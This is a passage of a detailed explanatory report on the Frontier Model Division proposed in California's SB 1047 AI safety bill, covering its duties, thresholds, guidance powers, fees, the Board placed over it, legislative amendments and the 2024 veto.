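# California SB 1047's Frontier Model Division: what it would have done, why it was removed and what followed

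## What SB 1047 was and how a bill can create a regulator

The Frontier Model Division was a proposed California state office for overseeing the developers of the largest and most expensive artificial intelligence models, often called frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, included it in Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which he introduced on February 7, 2024. In June, an Assembly committee put an appointed board over the Division. In August, amendments removed the Division but kept the board, and on September 29 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The Division therefore never hired anyone, collected a fee or issued a rule.

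### Which models and which harms

SB 1047's main duties fell on the developers of "covered models". In the version before the Assembly in June 2024, a newly trained model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Developers made the cost estimate themselves, and it had to be reasonable. Training runs a model through large amounts of data to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how inputs become outputs, and the operation count is a rough measure of the size of that job. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in its analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the required operations. By that estimate, the bill would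 not have applied to any model already on the market.

A model had to meet both conditions. A cost of $100 million for 10^26 operations works out to one dollar per 10^18 operations. Once computing became cheaper than that, a training run just over the 10^26 threshold would have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the bill. The committee wrote that if such cheaper models proved capable of catastrophic harm, the Legislature might have to lower the dollar threshold itself, because the Division would have no power to change it.

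The dollar figure was also added later. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2024), the March draft covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, whatever it had cost.

A company could also become the developer of a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training a finished model further on new data, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to do so. The final text added a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning.

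The bill's other central term was "critical harm". The June text listed:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did them;
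- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that was already public, so a developer would not have been responsible for a model that repeated a published recipe. The committee called its own wording of this exclusion imperfect, partly because the public information might have come from another advanced AI. The July 3 text partly addressed this concern by requiring the information to be available from sources other than a covered model (LegiScan, 2024).

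### What a developer had to do

The duties began before training, when a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, a plan for managing risks across the model's life. The protocol had to name the tests that would show whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, explain how those tests allowed for later modifications of the model, and set out the conditions for a full shutdown. It also had to state its requirements specifically enough that an outsider could check whether the company had followed them. Senior staff were responsible for carrying out the protocol, and the company had to review it every year.

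Up to July the protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's only definition of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), is the final text passed by both houses. It replaced the reasonable assurance standard with a duty of reasonable care.

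The bill required developers to assess whether a covered model could cause a critical harm, and to add safeguards, before using or releasing it. It prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Afterwards, the developer had to file a yearly certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. Reportable incidents included the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Until August, the bill sent these filings to the Division and required the certification to be made under penalty of perjury. Outside audits were to become compulsory in 2028, but the enrolled bill moved the date up to 2026.

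Early drafts let a developer avoid the heavier duties by certifying before training that a model would lack dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a company would have to test a model to make that judgment, but could not train the model until it had made it. The Assembly committee agreed that the order of steps was confusing, but it responded by removing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess the risks.

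The Attorney General, the state's elected chief lawyer, would have enforced the bill by suing developers for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of a base amount for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The base was originally the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. A June 5 amendment, shown in the text on LegiPlex, changed it to the market price of the computing power used in training. Because that computing power would have cost more than $100 million for a newly trained covered model, the maximum penalty would have started at about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The most drastic remedies, shutting down or deleting a model, required actual injury, damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The enrolled bill placed a similar restriction on the percentage penalties, which greatly limited what the state could do about a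 developer who had cut corners but had not yet hurt anyone.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, barred retaliation against employees who reported problems, and directed the state to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

### Sponsors, opponents and votes

In the California Legislature, the "author" of a bill is the legislator who carries it, while its "sponsors" are usually outside groups that propose it or organize support for it. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk; Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation.

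The registered opposition in June consisted largely of trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber complained that the requirements were vague and perhaps technically infeasible, and that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. The Chamber of Progress thought the rules would entrench the largest companies. Meta also opposed the bill. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote in a letter to lawmakers, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, instead registered as "support if amended".

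A California bill goes through committees and a floor vote in one house, then in the other. The Senate Judiciary Committee took up SB 1047 on April 2, 2024, and the Governmental Organization Committee followed on April 23. Because the bill would cost the state money, it also had to clear the Senate Appropriations Committee, which voted 7-0 on May 6 to place it on the suspense file, according to LegiScan's roll call records.

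The suspense file is the list where an appropriations committee places bills with a significant cost to the state. The committee later considers the whole list at one hearing, usually without further testimony, and decides on each bill in light of the others. It can release a bill, release it with amendments, or hold it, which normally ends the bill's chances for the year. A proposal for a new office is more vulnerable at this stage than a new duty on private companies, because the state has to pay for the office.

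SB 1047 came out of the Senate committee on May 16, and the full Senate passed it 32-1 on May 21. In the Assembly, the privacy committee heard it on June 18 and the Judiciary Committee on July 2. It left the Assembly's appropriations committee on August 15 with the amendments that removed the Division. The Assembly passed the bill 48-16 on August 28.

Because the Assembly had amended the bill, the Senate had to vote on it again, and did so the next day. Tech Policy Press's tracker entry (2024) lists the result as 30-9, while a LegiScan status entry lists it as 29-9. On either count, nine senators voted no, up from one in the Senate's earlier vote, although the bill had since been narrowed. The bill reached Newsom on September 9. He vetoed it on September 29, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, and the Legislature did not override him.

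### What a new regulator needs

A state office has the powers that a statute gives it, so a bill that sets up a regulator must create the office and list its work. SB 1047 did this in a short passage. In the July text, the Division "is hereby created within the Government Operations Agency", an existing agency that also houses the state's Department of Technology. The passage then lists the Division's tasks, mainly reviewing certifications and issuing guidance.

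The drafters put the developers' duties in the Business and Professions Code and the Division in the Government Code. This separation turned out to matter because, although the two parts referred to each other, the duties could stand without the Division as long as another body received the filings. The August amendments did roughly that, keeping most of the developers' duties and redirecting their filings to the Attorney General.

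The July text allowed the Governor to appoint an executive officer to run the office. The appointment required Senate confirmation, and the Governor could remove the officer at will. The officer would have served the Board of Frontier Models, which supervised the Division. Because the text said "may appoint", the Governor could have left the post empty.

If the July text had become law, lawmakers would still have had to vote the Division a budget, because SB 1047 itself appropriated nothing. The Division could have charged developers fees, including one for each certification, up to the reasonable cost of its work. But the fees would have gone into a special fund, which the Division could spend "only upon appropriation by the Legislature". Fees would probably have helped little at the start anyway, because the Division could collect certification fees only if there were covered models to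 certify, and the committee believed that none yet existed.

The last requirement is authority to make rules. A regulation, unlike guidance, has the force of law, and a California agency normally adopts one after public notice and comment. Under the June and July texts, the Division would have had to issue regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, resetting the number of operations that made a model "covered". That number could have determined whether the law applied to a company. If the Division had missed the first deadline, the figures in the statute would have stayed in force.

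Guidance is advice about how to meet a duty. Suppose the Division had recommended a test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the July text, a developer would only have had to "consider" the recommendation and could have chosen another test if it had good grounds. It might have had to defend that choice if the Attorney General later claimed that its safeguards were inadequate.

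A statute can blur that distinction by making guidance compulsory. Under the March draft, a developer who could not certify a model as safe would have had to implement all "covered guidance", which included the Division's publications, federal guidance and industry best practice. The Division could therefore have created obligations without adopting a regulation. In June the wording was changed so that developers had only to "consider" the guidance, which took away a good deal of the Division's power.

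The Division would also have had no power to fine a company or bring a case against it, and developers would not have needed its permission to train or release a model. It could have read a company's certification, concluded that the testing was inadequate and advised the Attorney General of a possible violation. The Attorney General alone would have decided whether to sue over a safety failure, and could have disregarded the Division's advice.

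## The Frontier Model Division as first proposed, February to May 2024

The bill introduced in February 2024 placed the Division within the California Department of Technology. It listed twelve duties for the Division but did not provide for a director, a board or a set number of staff. The Senate Judiciary Committee called the Division the "central governmental entity" overseeing frontier AI development in California.

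The Department of Technology was an unusual place for that job. Its director is the state's chief information officer, who advises the governor on information technology, sets technical policies for state agencies and tries to reduce duplication between their systems. None of the duties the committee listed for the director involved supervising private companies.

The Senate amended the bill five times before passing it in May. The April 16 text made the most important known changes to the Division, and the description below follows that version wherever it differs from the February text.

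### The Division's duties

The Division's first duty was to review developers' annual certifications and publish a summary of its findings. It also had to publish developers' reports of safety incidents with identifying details removed. Anonymity might have been hard to preserve. The Judiciary Committee thought only a handful of organizations could afford to train a covered model, so people who followed the industry could probably have guessed which company had reported, for example, losing its model weights.

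The Division also had to advise the Attorney General on possible violations. Under the bill as introduced in February, an Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe someone was breaking the law "shall commence a civil action", so a well-supported warning from the Division could have left the Attorney General little choice but to sue. The Division's advice carried less weight under the April 16 text, which changed "shall commence" to "may bring" and required the Attorney General to find a violation first.

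The Division would also have had to issue guidance, standards and best practices for preventing unreasonable risks from dangerous models, including more specific requirements for developers' duties under the bill. The April text required it to review this guidance at least every 24 months.

It also set a deadline of July 1, 2026 for guidance on the technical thresholds and benchmarks that helped determine whether a model was covered. This seems to answer the Judiciary Committee's question about who would decide which benchmarks showed that a smaller model performed as well as a 10^26-operation one. *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, a post in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter that opposed the bill, described the guidance as a power to expand the range of models under the Division's jurisdiction. That is partly right, because the Division's choice of benchmarks could have affected which smaller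 models counted as equivalent, though it could not have changed the 10^26 figure in the statute.

The Division would have had to set up a system for accrediting outside auditors, who would certify that developers were following its standards. Accreditation would last three years and could be extended. The April text called the system "optional", but this probably changed little, because the February text had not required developers to hire an accredited auditor either. Both versions required developers to audit their own safety protocols, using third parties "as appropriate".

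A stranger task was drafting model jury instructions, the standard directions a judge gives jurors about what they must decide. The Division would have submitted its drafts to the Judicial Council, the policymaking body of California's courts. In February, the instructions were for lawsuits by people whom a covered model's hazardous capability had injured. The Division had to consider five factors when drafting them:

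- how rigorous and detailed the developer's safety protocol was;
- how it compared with the protocols of similar developers;
- the quality of the developer's safeguards and testing;
- whether the developer had followed its protocol, and whether following it fully might have prevented the harm;
- how carefully the developer had investigated and measured the model's risks.

The second factor would have given companies a reason to keep up with their competitors, since a jury might hold a comparatively weak protocol against them. The April version applied the instructions to cases involving violations of the bill's developer duties and made clear that the Judicial Council could decline to adopt them. Hyperdimensional argued that the Division could use the instructions to set the terms of perjury trials. The clause did not mention perjury, and the February version covered only suits by injured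 people.

The bill also required the Division to organize confidential forums where developers could share ways of managing dangerous models. Competitors who meet privately to discuss their products risk violating antitrust law, which bars companies from colluding against customers or rivals. The Division was to run the forums in compliance with state and federal antitrust rules, from which the bill gave no exemption.

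Two more duties concerned emergencies. California's governor can proclaim a state of emergency and then use powers that are not normally available. The Division would have had to describe the kinds of AI safety events that would probably qualify and the responses the governor could order. It would also have had to appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim an emergency. Under the bill, the guidance could not restrict the governor's authority.

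The Division's remaining work would have been mostly advisory. It would have helped the Legislature with AI bills when asked, and monitored safety risks and the market for AI models. It would also have appointed a committee on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, modify and redistribute. That committee would have written testing guidelines for open-source models without hazardous capabilities, and considered whether tax credits or other incentives for developers of smaller open models were feasible.

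### What developers had to certify

The filings a developer had to make depended on its own judgment. In the February text, this was the "positive safety determination", a conclusion that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a covered model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause one of the bill's critical harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model.

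The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for what others might do to the model after training, such as training it further, connecting it to new tools or removing its safeguards. A model could qualify more easily if it would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than either a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or a model that had already qualified.

A developer that reached this conclusion before training had to send the Division a certification, under penalty of perjury, explaining its reasons. It then avoided most of the bill's heavier duties, including the safety protocol and the annual certification. The April 16 text renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it voluntary, so a developer could skip the determination and accept all the duties.

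Perjury requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime. The bill also came to protect such mistakes from civil penalties. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, under the March version a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

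In February, the perjury penalty applied only to the certification made before training. The Judiciary Committee suggested making the certification process consistent at every stage of development. The April 16 text did this by extending the penalty to the certification made after a finished model was tested. It also extended the penalty to the annual certification. These changes increased the number of documents for which an executive could face prosecution.

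The committee thought most developers would be unable to rule out hazardous capabilities before training. It answered the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about the order of the steps by saying that a company that failed to qualify could still train. Such a company would have had to put safeguards in place and file more papers, so most developers would have had to submit the full set of filings.

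### One developer's filings

Suppose a company planned to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations under the April 16 text. The bill would have covered the model regardless of its cost. The model would have used about twenty times as many operations as the largest models of the time, so the company could hardly have been confident in advance about what it could do. For that reason, assume the company started training on March 2, 2026 without claiming an exemption.

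| Date | Event | What the company sends the Division |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2, 2026 | The company prepares to train the model | A copy of its safety and security protocol |
| April 10 | The company changes its protocol | The updated protocol, by April 24 (10 business days) |
| May 12, 9 a.m. | Staff discover that an outsider has copied the model's weights | An incident report, by 9 a.m. on May 15 (72 hours) |
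| June 30 | Training ends and the company starts testing the model's capabilities | Nothing |
| September 1 | The company releases the model to the public | Nothing |
| Once a year, on a date the Division chooses | The company reviews its compliance | A certification under penalty of perjury, with any fee the Division charges |

In its annual certification, the company would have described the model's actual or possible hazardous capabilities, given its test results and assessed the risk that the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent harm. The Division could have required other useful information and chosen the format.

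The 72-hour deadline started when the company learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Besides the theft or escape of weights, reportable incidents included a critical failure of the controls on a model and unauthorized use of a hazardous capability. The February text also counted any sustained unsafe behavior that a model engaged in without a user's request. By April, that behavior counted only if it materially increased the risk that a hazardous capability would be used.

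If the company's tests had gone well and it had concluded on August 1 that the finished model qualified for the exemption, it would instead have owed the Division one sworn certification with its reasons, test methods and results. This was due "within 90 days and no more than 30 days after" release. The bill didn't make clear when the 90 days began. If they began when the company reached its conclusion, they would have ended on October 30, but the 30 days after release would have ended on October 1, making that the deadline. The company would not have owed annual certifications for the model afterwards.

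In both cases, the Division could have received the test results after the public had started using the model. It would have had the company's testing plan before training began, as part of the protocol, but the bill did not require the company to send the results before release. If the Division had set its annual filing date in March, the company in the table could have reported a dangerous capability six months after releasing the model.

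The Division also had no deadline for reading a protocol, and could not reject one, order another test or postpone a release. It could not inspect developers' offices or question their staff. It could demand records only from operators of large computing clusters, who had to keep records of their customer checks for seven years and give them to the Division or the Attorney General on request.

### How the guidance became binding

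The Division could have influenced developers most through its guidance. The bill required a company without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance" before it started training, and a company seeking an exemption to incorporate the guidance into its reasoning. These requirements applied whether or not the company agreed with the guidance or found it suitable for its model.

Suppose the Division had recommended that developers hire biologists to fine-tune a model and see whether it could then help someone make a pathogen. The company in the example would have had to run that test. If it had refused, the Attorney General could have sued for a civil penalty even if the model had harmed no one, and the rule the company broke would have come from the Division's recommendation.

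The safety protocol also had to meet any further criteria in the Division's guidance, so the Division could have added to the protocol's required contents. Its research could have undermined exemptions too. A developer could not rely on an exemption if it had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks, which included any risk the Division had identified before the developer released the model.

In the February text, covered guidance included the Division's own guidance and that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards. It also included industry best practices, standards generally accepted by academic or nonprofit experts, and standards from standard-setting organizations. The April text removed the last two groups, so the Division's publications made up a larger share of the remaining sources for developers to follow.

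A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said it was unclear what would qualify as an industry best practice or a standard-setting organization. The coalition wanted the state to wait for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body then working on testing standards. Wiener replied that the definition was deliberately open-ended, because nobody could yet specify all the right guidelines for a changing field. The Judiciary Committee accepted that goal but called the language "arguably overly vague".

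The coalition had a point about best practices in particular. The definition included safety practices used by developers of comparable models, so if one leading company adopted an expensive new test, its rivals might have had to adopt it too. If two companies followed conflicting practices, other developers would have had no rule for choosing between them. Guidance from the Division would at least have come from one office, which could have resolved such conflicts.

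The requirement to implement all covered guidance was still in the June 5 text, two weeks after the Senate passed the bill, but amendments weakened it later that month.

### Fees, the fund and the Senate's cost estimate

The bill required the Division to charge fees that covered its reasonable costs, but the fees could fund only duties under the section of law that created the Division. They could not have funded the CalCompute public computing cluster, which had its own section, and they probably could not have funded the Attorney General's lawsuits.

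The Division could not spend the fees until the Legislature appropriated them, so companies could have paid in full before the Division could use the money. The bill directed only the fees into the Division's fund, although Hyperdimensional described the Division as funded by both fines and fees.

The newsletter guessed that the Division would start with dozens of employees and charge tens of thousands of dollars or more for a certification. If five developers had each submitted two certifications a year at $50,000 apiece, the Division would have collected $500,000 a year, which might have covered a few specialists. Paying dozens of employees would have required much higher fees, many more filings or taxpayer money.

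Before the bill reached the Senate floor, staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee estimated its cost to the state. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), an online record of the bill's documents, lists committee analyses dated May 3 and May 16. Hyperdimensional reported that the committee had named "increased incarceration costs" as one of the bill's leading expenses, but did not give a dollar figure for them or for the Division.

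The estimate included incarceration costs because the bill would have required people to sign new documents under penalty of perjury, which can carry jail or prison time. Training or releasing a dangerous model could have led to a civil lawsuit under the bill, while the criminal risk came from lying in a certification. Hyperdimensional therefore overstated the entry when it presented it as the cost of "criminalizing AI development". Wiener also said that perjury charges would be for extreme cases of lying to the government. Only a handful of companies were likely to file, so the state probably would not have imprisoned many people.

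In a routine step, the appropriations committee placed SB 1047 on the suspense file at its May 6 hearing. In the transcript published by the news organization CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), chair Anna Caballero told members that only three of the day's 99 measures were eligible for an immediate vote to pass and that all the others were candidates for the suspense file. The decision therefore does not suggest that senators were especially worried about the Division's cost.

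### Calls for a stronger Division

Industry groups objected to the bill's demands on developers, while the Senate Judiciary Committee worried that the state might not be able to check whether developers were meeting them. In its analysis, the committee suggested that Wiener strengthen the role of the Division and the Attorney General, perhaps by allowing or requiring audits by the government or accredited outsiders. It also recommended "building up the resources" of the Division because the subject was so technical.

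The committee drew on a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute supported SB 1047 but objected that large technology companies would be "grading their own homework". It suggested that the bill either authorize the Division to audit developers itself or require audits by independent firms that the Division had certified.

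The first option would have given the Division direct access to evidence, rather than making it rely on what companies chose to write in their certifications. But it would have required skilled staff, whom a new office without a guaranteed budget might have struggled to hire. Using private auditors would have taken less state money. The bill already required the Division to accredit them, and mainly lacked a requirement that developers use them. However, companies would probably have chosen and paid their own auditors, who might then have been reluctant to fail a client.

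The institute also worried that private money could influence the department that would house the Division. The bill allowed the Department of Technology to accept private donations for CalCompute, and the institute expected much of that money to come from the companies that the bill regulated. It warned that the state's future regulation could become beholden to those donors, and asked for limits on their role and for public funding where possible.

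On April 23, Wiener told the Senate Governmental Organization Committee that the bill now included amendments agreed after the Judiciary hearing, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). The previous week's version had clarified several definitions and added the threshold guidance, and it still let the Department of Technology accept private donations for CalCompute. It did not give the Division power to audit developers, and a requirement that developers hire outside auditors entered the bill only after it reached the Assembly.

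## A board is placed over the Division, June and July 2024

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 1047 to require outside audits and give the Division a say in which models the bill covered. The committee thought these powers needed supervision, so it also placed a five-member Board of Frontier Models over the Division.

The amendments were long and arrived late. At the June 18 hearing, vice chair Joe Patterson said people had stood outside his office the day before, trying to work out what the changes did. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, apologized for the short notice, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Wiener accepted the amendments, and the committee approved the bill 8-0, according to the bill-tracking site Plural Policy.

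### Audits, thresholds and the case for a board

Under the Senate's version, the Division would have accredited auditors, but developers would not have had to hire them. The committee's version would have required developers, starting January 1, 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. An auditor could have held up a release by withholding the certificate, so the Division would have gained indirect influence over releases by deciding who could be an auditor.

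The committee also let the Division change the number of training operations that made a model "covered", through yearly regulations starting in 2027. It worried that a fixed number could prove too high or too low. Better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, and the European Union had already set a comparable threshold at that level. But models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless. If they were still covered five years later, when much larger models existed, developers' filings for them could overwhelm the Division.

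The committee thought the Division would now determine who had to follow the bill and how strictly. This slightly overstated the Division's control over strictness, because only the Attorney General could sue over a safety failure. But the Division's accreditation standards could have affected how much evidence auditors demanded from companies.

The committee wanted the Board to provide transparency, accountability and public participation. It hoped that leaders with varied perspectives would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias". A board would probably also have made the work more open, because California law generally requires state boards to meet in public, while an office with a single head can decide in private.

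The amendments also moved the Division from the Department of Technology to that department's parent, the Government Operations Agency. The committee gave no reason, but the move partly addressed the Future of Life Institute's concern about donations, because the regulator would no longer be part of the department that could accept private money for CalCompute.

### The five seats

The Board was to have five members from January 1, 2026, a year before the Division's first threshold regulation was due.

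| Required background | Who chooses the member | Does the Senate confirm the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source community | Governor | Yes |
| AI industry | Governor | Yes |
| Academia | Governor | Yes |
| None | Speaker of the Assembly | No |
| None | Senate Rules Committee | No |

The law firm Orrick (2024) wrote that the Board would include government representatives. The Legislature could have chosen government officials for its two seats, but the bill did not require it to.

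The Governor would have appointed three of the Board's five members. The bill set no terms of office, and under California's general rule an official without a fixed term serves at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. The Governor could therefore probably have dismissed a majority of the Board at any time.

The Governor's power to appoint and dismiss the executive officer added to this influence, because the officer was the Board's administrative head. The Board had no say in the appointment.

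The bill did not explain what the Board's "direct supervision" of the Division involved. It assigned the work, including writing guidance and adopting regulations, to the Division. The text did not make clear whether three Board members could have blocked a new threshold that the Division proposed.

The committee's analysis listed "fleshing out the structure and responsibilities" of the Board among the subjects Wiener had agreed to keep working on. The July 3 text left the wording of the Board's provisions almost unchanged.

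### How far the Division could have moved the thresholds

At the hearing, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the Division's "expanded authority to change the threshold for a covered model". That authority covered only the number of operations, not the minimum cost for newly trained models. The law firm Foley (2024) advised businesses that the $100 million minimum was the key number to watch.

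A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $60 million would have fallen below both the computing and cost thresholds in the bill's starting definition. If the Division had then lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the model would have had six times the necessary operations but would still have cost $40 million too little, so only the Legislature could have brought it under the bill.

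The effect of any new threshold therefore depended on the price of computing. If 10^18 operations cost *p* dollars, then $100 million buys 10^26 ÷ *p* operations. A new model had to exceed both that number and the Division's threshold, so the larger of the two was the real limit. The table shows this limit at three possible prices.

| Price of 10^18 operations | Threshold lowered to 10^25 | Threshold kept at 10^26 | Threshold raised to 10^27 |
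|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| $1.00 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| $0.50 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^27 |

At a price of $1 or less per 10^18 operations, lowering the threshold below 10^26 would have changed nothing, but raising it could still have exempted models. Computing tends to become cheaper, and the bill adjusted the $100 million figure upward for inflation from 2026, so the Division would probably have found it easier to narrow the bill's coverage of new models than to expand it.

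The $100 million cost limit might have excluded the committee's own example of a dangerous model, one trained with 10^25 operations. Such a model would have cost more than $100 million only if 10^18 operations cost more than $10. The committee knew about the limit but still presented the Division's new power as a way to respond to such models.

The Division would have had much more freedom with fine-tuning. A separate threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations, determined when responsibility for a fine-tuned model passed to the company that had fine-tuned it. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible for the altered copies it controlled and had to plan for the risks of copies that others altered.

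The committee suspected that the bill's fine-tuning threshold, 30 percent of the operations needed for a new covered model, was far too high. It cited leaked specifications, which it warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of the reported training data. Under the bill's threshold, someone could therefore have changed a model a great deal without becoming responsible for it.

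The Division could have responded by lowering the fine-tuning threshold, and the June and July texts set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. If the Division had set the threshold at 10^23 operations, and assuming 10^18 operations cost $1, a company could have become a developer by spending just over $100,000 to adapt someone else's covered model. It would have had to submit a safety protocol and yearly certifications to the state, and from 2028 it would have needed an auditor.

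Wiener told the committee that the bill was about models costing at least $100 million to train and that this figure was "staying unchanged". That was accurate for the original models, but the threshold did not protect a smaller company that adapted one, at least until the August amendments added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

The bill did limit the Division's choice of numbers. Its regulations had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, and they had to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm. The Division also had to take into account:

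- how much computing power developers had used to train covered models that were reasonably likely to cause or enable a critical harm;
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- the views of academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community.

A company that disagreed with a new threshold could probably have used these requirements to challenge it in court. But the computing evidence concerned only models that the bill already covered. It would have shown little about smaller ones, so the Division would have needed other research to justify a lower threshold.

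The original thresholds would have stayed in force until the Division adopted a regulation, so developers would have had a definition even if the Division started slowly. For the same reason, a governor who disliked the law would have faced less pressure to staff the Division or fill the Board.

### Guidance that developers could reject

The committee gave the Division new powers over audits and thresholds but weakened the Division's guidance. It deleted several provisions that made the guidance binding, along with the definition of "covered guidance", which the Senate Judiciary Committee had found arguably too vague.

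| Subject | June 5 text | Committee's June text |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance in general | Developers without an exemption must "implement all covered guidance" before training | Developers "shall consider applicable guidance" when meeting their duties |
| Safety and security protocol | Must meet any further criteria in the Division's guidance | Must meet only the criteria in the bill |
| Annual certification | Must include other useful information chosen by the Division | The bill itself lists the minimum contents |
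| Accredited auditors | Certify that a developer follows the Division's standards and best practices | Certify that a developer meets its duties under the bill |

The new wording also applied to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and "other reputable standard-setting organizations". The Division would have been one of several sources a developer had to consider, and the bill did not rank them.

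A company could now have turned down a test that the Division recommended, but cost alone would probably have been a weak reason. Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that researches how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, told the hearing that such testing usually took less than ten weeks. He put its cost at between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, a small percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run.

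The committee left in a confusing phrase that allowed the Division's guidance to include "more specific components of or requirements under" the developers' duties. Developers only had to consider the guidance, so a requirement that appeared only there would probably not have bound them. It could still have influenced a court's view of whether a developer's precautions were reasonable.

Wiener pointed to the change when Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked about the Division's workload. Irwin liked the idea of the Division but knew from her own work on cybersecurity how hard it was for government to hire technical experts. She suggested giving the Division fewer functions or relying on federal standards. Wiener replied that the state had to be willing to pay the necessary salaries and that the Division's responsibilities were "quite doable". He also expected further changes to the Division.

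Irwin's concern was reasonable, because the Division would still have had to write the guidance even though companies could choose whether to follow it. The same amendments would also have required it to issue a threshold regulation every year and accredit enough auditors for a compulsory system.

### The July 3 text

The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9-1 on July 2, subject to amendments that appeared in the next day's text. The amendments removed the Division's power to accredit auditors, according to the version on LegiScan. The Foley summary, also from July, still listed accreditation among the Division's powers.

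Developers would still have needed an outside audit every year from 2028, but they could have hired an auditor without the state's approval. The bill would have required auditors to follow the profession's best practices, and the Division would have issued guidance on them. The audit report would have had to assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, identify any violations and recommend improvements. The developer would have sent the report to the Division with its annual certification.

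Developers also no longer needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. A company whose audit report found many violations would still have met the requirement to be audited, although the Attorney General could have sued over the violations. The Division would have learned more from a detailed report than from a certificate, but it would have lost its influence over who wrote the report and whether a release could go ahead.

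Accreditation had been one of the committee's two reasons for creating the Board. Two weeks later it was gone, and the Board remained.

Smaller changes would have let the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner, who enforces state employment law, pass whistleblower complaints to the Division when they thought this would serve the public interest. The Division might then have heard from a company's employees as well as its executives. Division employees could have reported violations by the Division to the State Auditor, who was outside the Board's chain of command.

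The July version of the bill also required the Division to incorporate the listed factors into its proposed jury instructions, including an explanation of how its own regulations should figure in the instructions. The June version had required it only to consider those factors.

The July text also narrowed the harms the Division had to consider when setting thresholds. Damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted only if a model had provided precise instructions for the attack. Harm from a covered model combined with other software counted only if the model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause it.

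Under the July text, fines for violations from 2026 onward still did not depend on any harm, although Wiener had told the June hearing that the Attorney General could sue "only if a catastrophic harm has happened".

### Capture and political control

A regulator is "captured" when it starts to serve the companies it oversees. The Board's industry seat created some risk of this, though one member out of five could not have controlled a vote. But if the Division had struggled to hire experts, as Irwin feared, an industry member who had worked on large models could have warned it that a proposed test was useless or easy to evade.

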